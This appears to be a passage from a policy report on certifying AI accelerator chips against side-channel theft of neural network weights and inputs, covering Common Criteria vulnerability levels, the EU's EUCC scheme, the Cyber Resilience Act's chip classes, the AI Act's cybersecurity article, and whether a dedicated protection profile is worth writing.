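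It is unclear whether leakage during inference would count as defeating a security requirement. Secure storage is one of the requirements, so a laboratory could argue that an attacker who extracts the weights has defeated it. The developer could reply that the stored file is still encrypted and that the requirement doesn't cover computation. PSA JSA's list of threats doesn't settle the question, since it includes only impersonation, interception of network traffic and abuse of the firmware.

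The answer could decide whether a camera passes, because stealing the shared weights scored 13 points in the imagined attack on a doorbell, and AVA_VAN.3 requires the easiest successful attack to score at least 21. The developer must at least describe which physical attacks the camera resists, so a buyer could check whether side channels are among them.

### The EU's Common Criteria scheme

The European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC) is voluntary. It has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces EU countries' national schemes. Certificates at the "substantial" level correspond to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and those at the "high" level to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5.

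The EUCC sets the procedure for evaluations, while the developer's security target defines their scope, which can include an NPU, its weights and physical side channels. However, AVA_VAN.4 and 5 are normally available only for established categories, such as smart cards and similar devices, or for products covered by a recognised protection profile. A maker of AI accelerators that wants one of these levels may therefore need a profile first.

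The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme's rules on certifying a series of products and keeping certificates up to date, which could make certification more practical for products that change quickly. A chip maker with several versions of one accelerator might avoid repeating the whole evaluation for each. But versions with different numbers of multipliers could leak differently, so a laboratory would need evidence that its results apply to all of them.

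### Chip classes under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some categories face stricter checks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392*, which entered into force on 21 December 2025, describes these categories in detail.

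| Class | Chips | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, custom chips (ASICs) and FPGAs with security-related functions | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers designed for AVA_VAN.2 or 3 | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart cards and secure elements designed for AVA_VAN.4 or higher | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme if the Commission makes that compulsory |

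None of these categories names AI accelerators. A product's "core functionality" determines its class, so adding an NPU to a microcontroller doesn't change the class. The STM32N6 would probably be in class II, because its SESIP level 3 certificate suggests that ST designed it to resist AVA_VAN.3 attackers.

A separate accelerator chip would be an ASIC, and would be in class I only if it had security functions that "aim to secure other products, networks or services". An accelerator that encrypts only its own weights might not qualify. Even a tamper-resistant accelerator would not move up to class II, because that class has no category for ASICs.

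The AVA_VAN levels in these definitions only sort chips into classes. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that they are not a general rule for well-secured products. They also don't specify which parts of a chip a laboratory should attack. Eurosmart, the smart-security industry's association, called in *CRA* for more precise descriptions of tamper-resistant products and chips to prevent misclassification.

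The classes also apply to finished products. Home security cameras and smart door locks are in class I, whatever chips they contain. A camera maker can't rely only on the chip's certificate, because the Act requires it to consider the security of the whole product.

The Act's general requirements may matter more for neural networks than the chip classes do. Products must protect the confidentiality of "stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data, personal or other". Weights and inputs are data the chip processes, so in principle this requirement covers them during inference as well as in storage. The Act doesn't mention power use or electromagnetic emissions.

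How much protection a product needs depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. A camera maker could reasonably decide that stolen weights would hurt mainly its own business and accept the risk. Leakage of a visitor's face would be harder to dismiss, although the manufacturer could point out that an attacker would need to bring equipment close to the camera. The law therefore gives a stronger reason to protect inputs than weights, but most published masked designs protect only the weights.

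### The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It lists types of attack that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". Model theft can count as a confidentiality attack, but the article doesn't mention side channels or set requirements for chips.

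Many edge devices, such as a doorbell that only detects parcels, would not be high-risk under the Act. The Act also excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as a typical face-recognition lock. A medical scanner that uses a neural network for diagnosis probably would be high-risk.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delays the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The date is August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) confirms that the Act takes full effect in 2028.

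*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. The extra time is useful because providers need technical standards to know what Article 15 means in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems in 2025. That standard could specify when providers should consider physical access, but it would apply to complete AI systems and might leave chip testing to other standards.

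Under the AI Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15, but only for the requirements it covers. For example, a certificate for a secure enclave could support a claim about key storage, but it would not show that the weights stay secret on the NPU next to it.

### Standards for AI hardware

Standards bodies have described the problem but have not provided a test for it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes model extraction through side channels and cites Batina and colleagues' work. ETSI, a European standards body, published a report in 2022 on the role of hardware in AI security. ETSI's later baseline requirements for AI systems mostly concern how organisations design, deploy and maintain them. ISO/IEC's project 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. A laboratory couldn't use any of these documents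 to pass or fail an NPU, because they don't specify a trace count or a standard for judging the stolen copy of a model.

GlobalPlatform, the industry body that maintains SESIP, could act more quickly by adding a requirement for confidential inference to SESIP's catalogue. There is a precedent in the smart-camera profile, where PSA JSA included a requirement for authenticated access control that wasn't yet in the catalogue and expected a later version to add it.

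A new profile's usefulness would depend partly on international recognition. The United States, Korea and Singapore issue certificates under the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement, so an international working group could write one profile for all three. China is not a member, and a chip maker selling there might need a separate evaluation. Any of these countries may also have national requirements for AI hardware that apply only to government purchases.

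### Whether a dedicated profile is worth having

The most obvious objection to certifying AI accelerators is that evaluation is slow. If it took as long as the SPU300's, the chip maker might already be launching its next accelerator by the time it finished. New attacks, such as the one in *Kraken*, can also make a rating too high within a year or so.

Profiles can also take a long time to write and revise. The National Information Assurance Partnership took about 15 months to publish the first version of its computing-platform profile and released version 2.0 four years later. The smart-camera profile went from first draft to release in less than four months, but it mostly combines existing SESIP requirements. A profile for weight leakage would need new test methods.

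These delays are a reason to keep attack details out of the profile. The profile could define the assets, the attacker and the pass criterion, while a separate document could list current attacks and example scores. The attack list could then be updated without rewriting the profile. Smart-card laboratories already work roughly this way.

Weak demand is a more serious problem. The chip maker would have to pay for the evaluation, but the camera maker owns the weights, and the person who buys the camera loses little if someone copies them. Camera makers could demand certified NPUs, but many use public networks or small models that a competitor could retrain cheaply. Demand would probably be strongest among companies with valuable private models, and among hospitals and governments that want to protect inputs.

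Government buyers can strongly influence certification. NIAP's computing-platform profile includes a use case for devices that handle classified information, and DSC-iTC added post-quantum cryptography to its profile in 2025. A similar procurement rule for AI hardware would give chip makers a reason to pay for certification.

The main benefit of a profile would be that buyers could compare chip makers' claims. One chip maker can now advertise encrypted weights, another a secure enclave, and a third a design that passed a t-test with two million traces. A buyer can't tell from these claims which chip would make theft hardest. If all three chips met the same profile, the buyer would at least know that a laboratory had considered the same assets and attackers for each.

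A common profile with weak requirements could also do harm. An AVA_VAN.1 certificate that named model weights might reassure buyers even though no laboratory had measured a side-channel trace. Under exact conformance, a vendor with much better protection couldn't use the certificate to show it.

An optional requirement for confidential inference would therefore be a better first step than a whole new profile. SESIP suits this best, because many edge chips already have SESIP certificates and developers can choose requirements from its catalogue. Chip makers whose customers don't need the protection could leave it out, and laboratories could gain experience with a few products before anyone wrote a stricter profile for the EUCC's highest levels.
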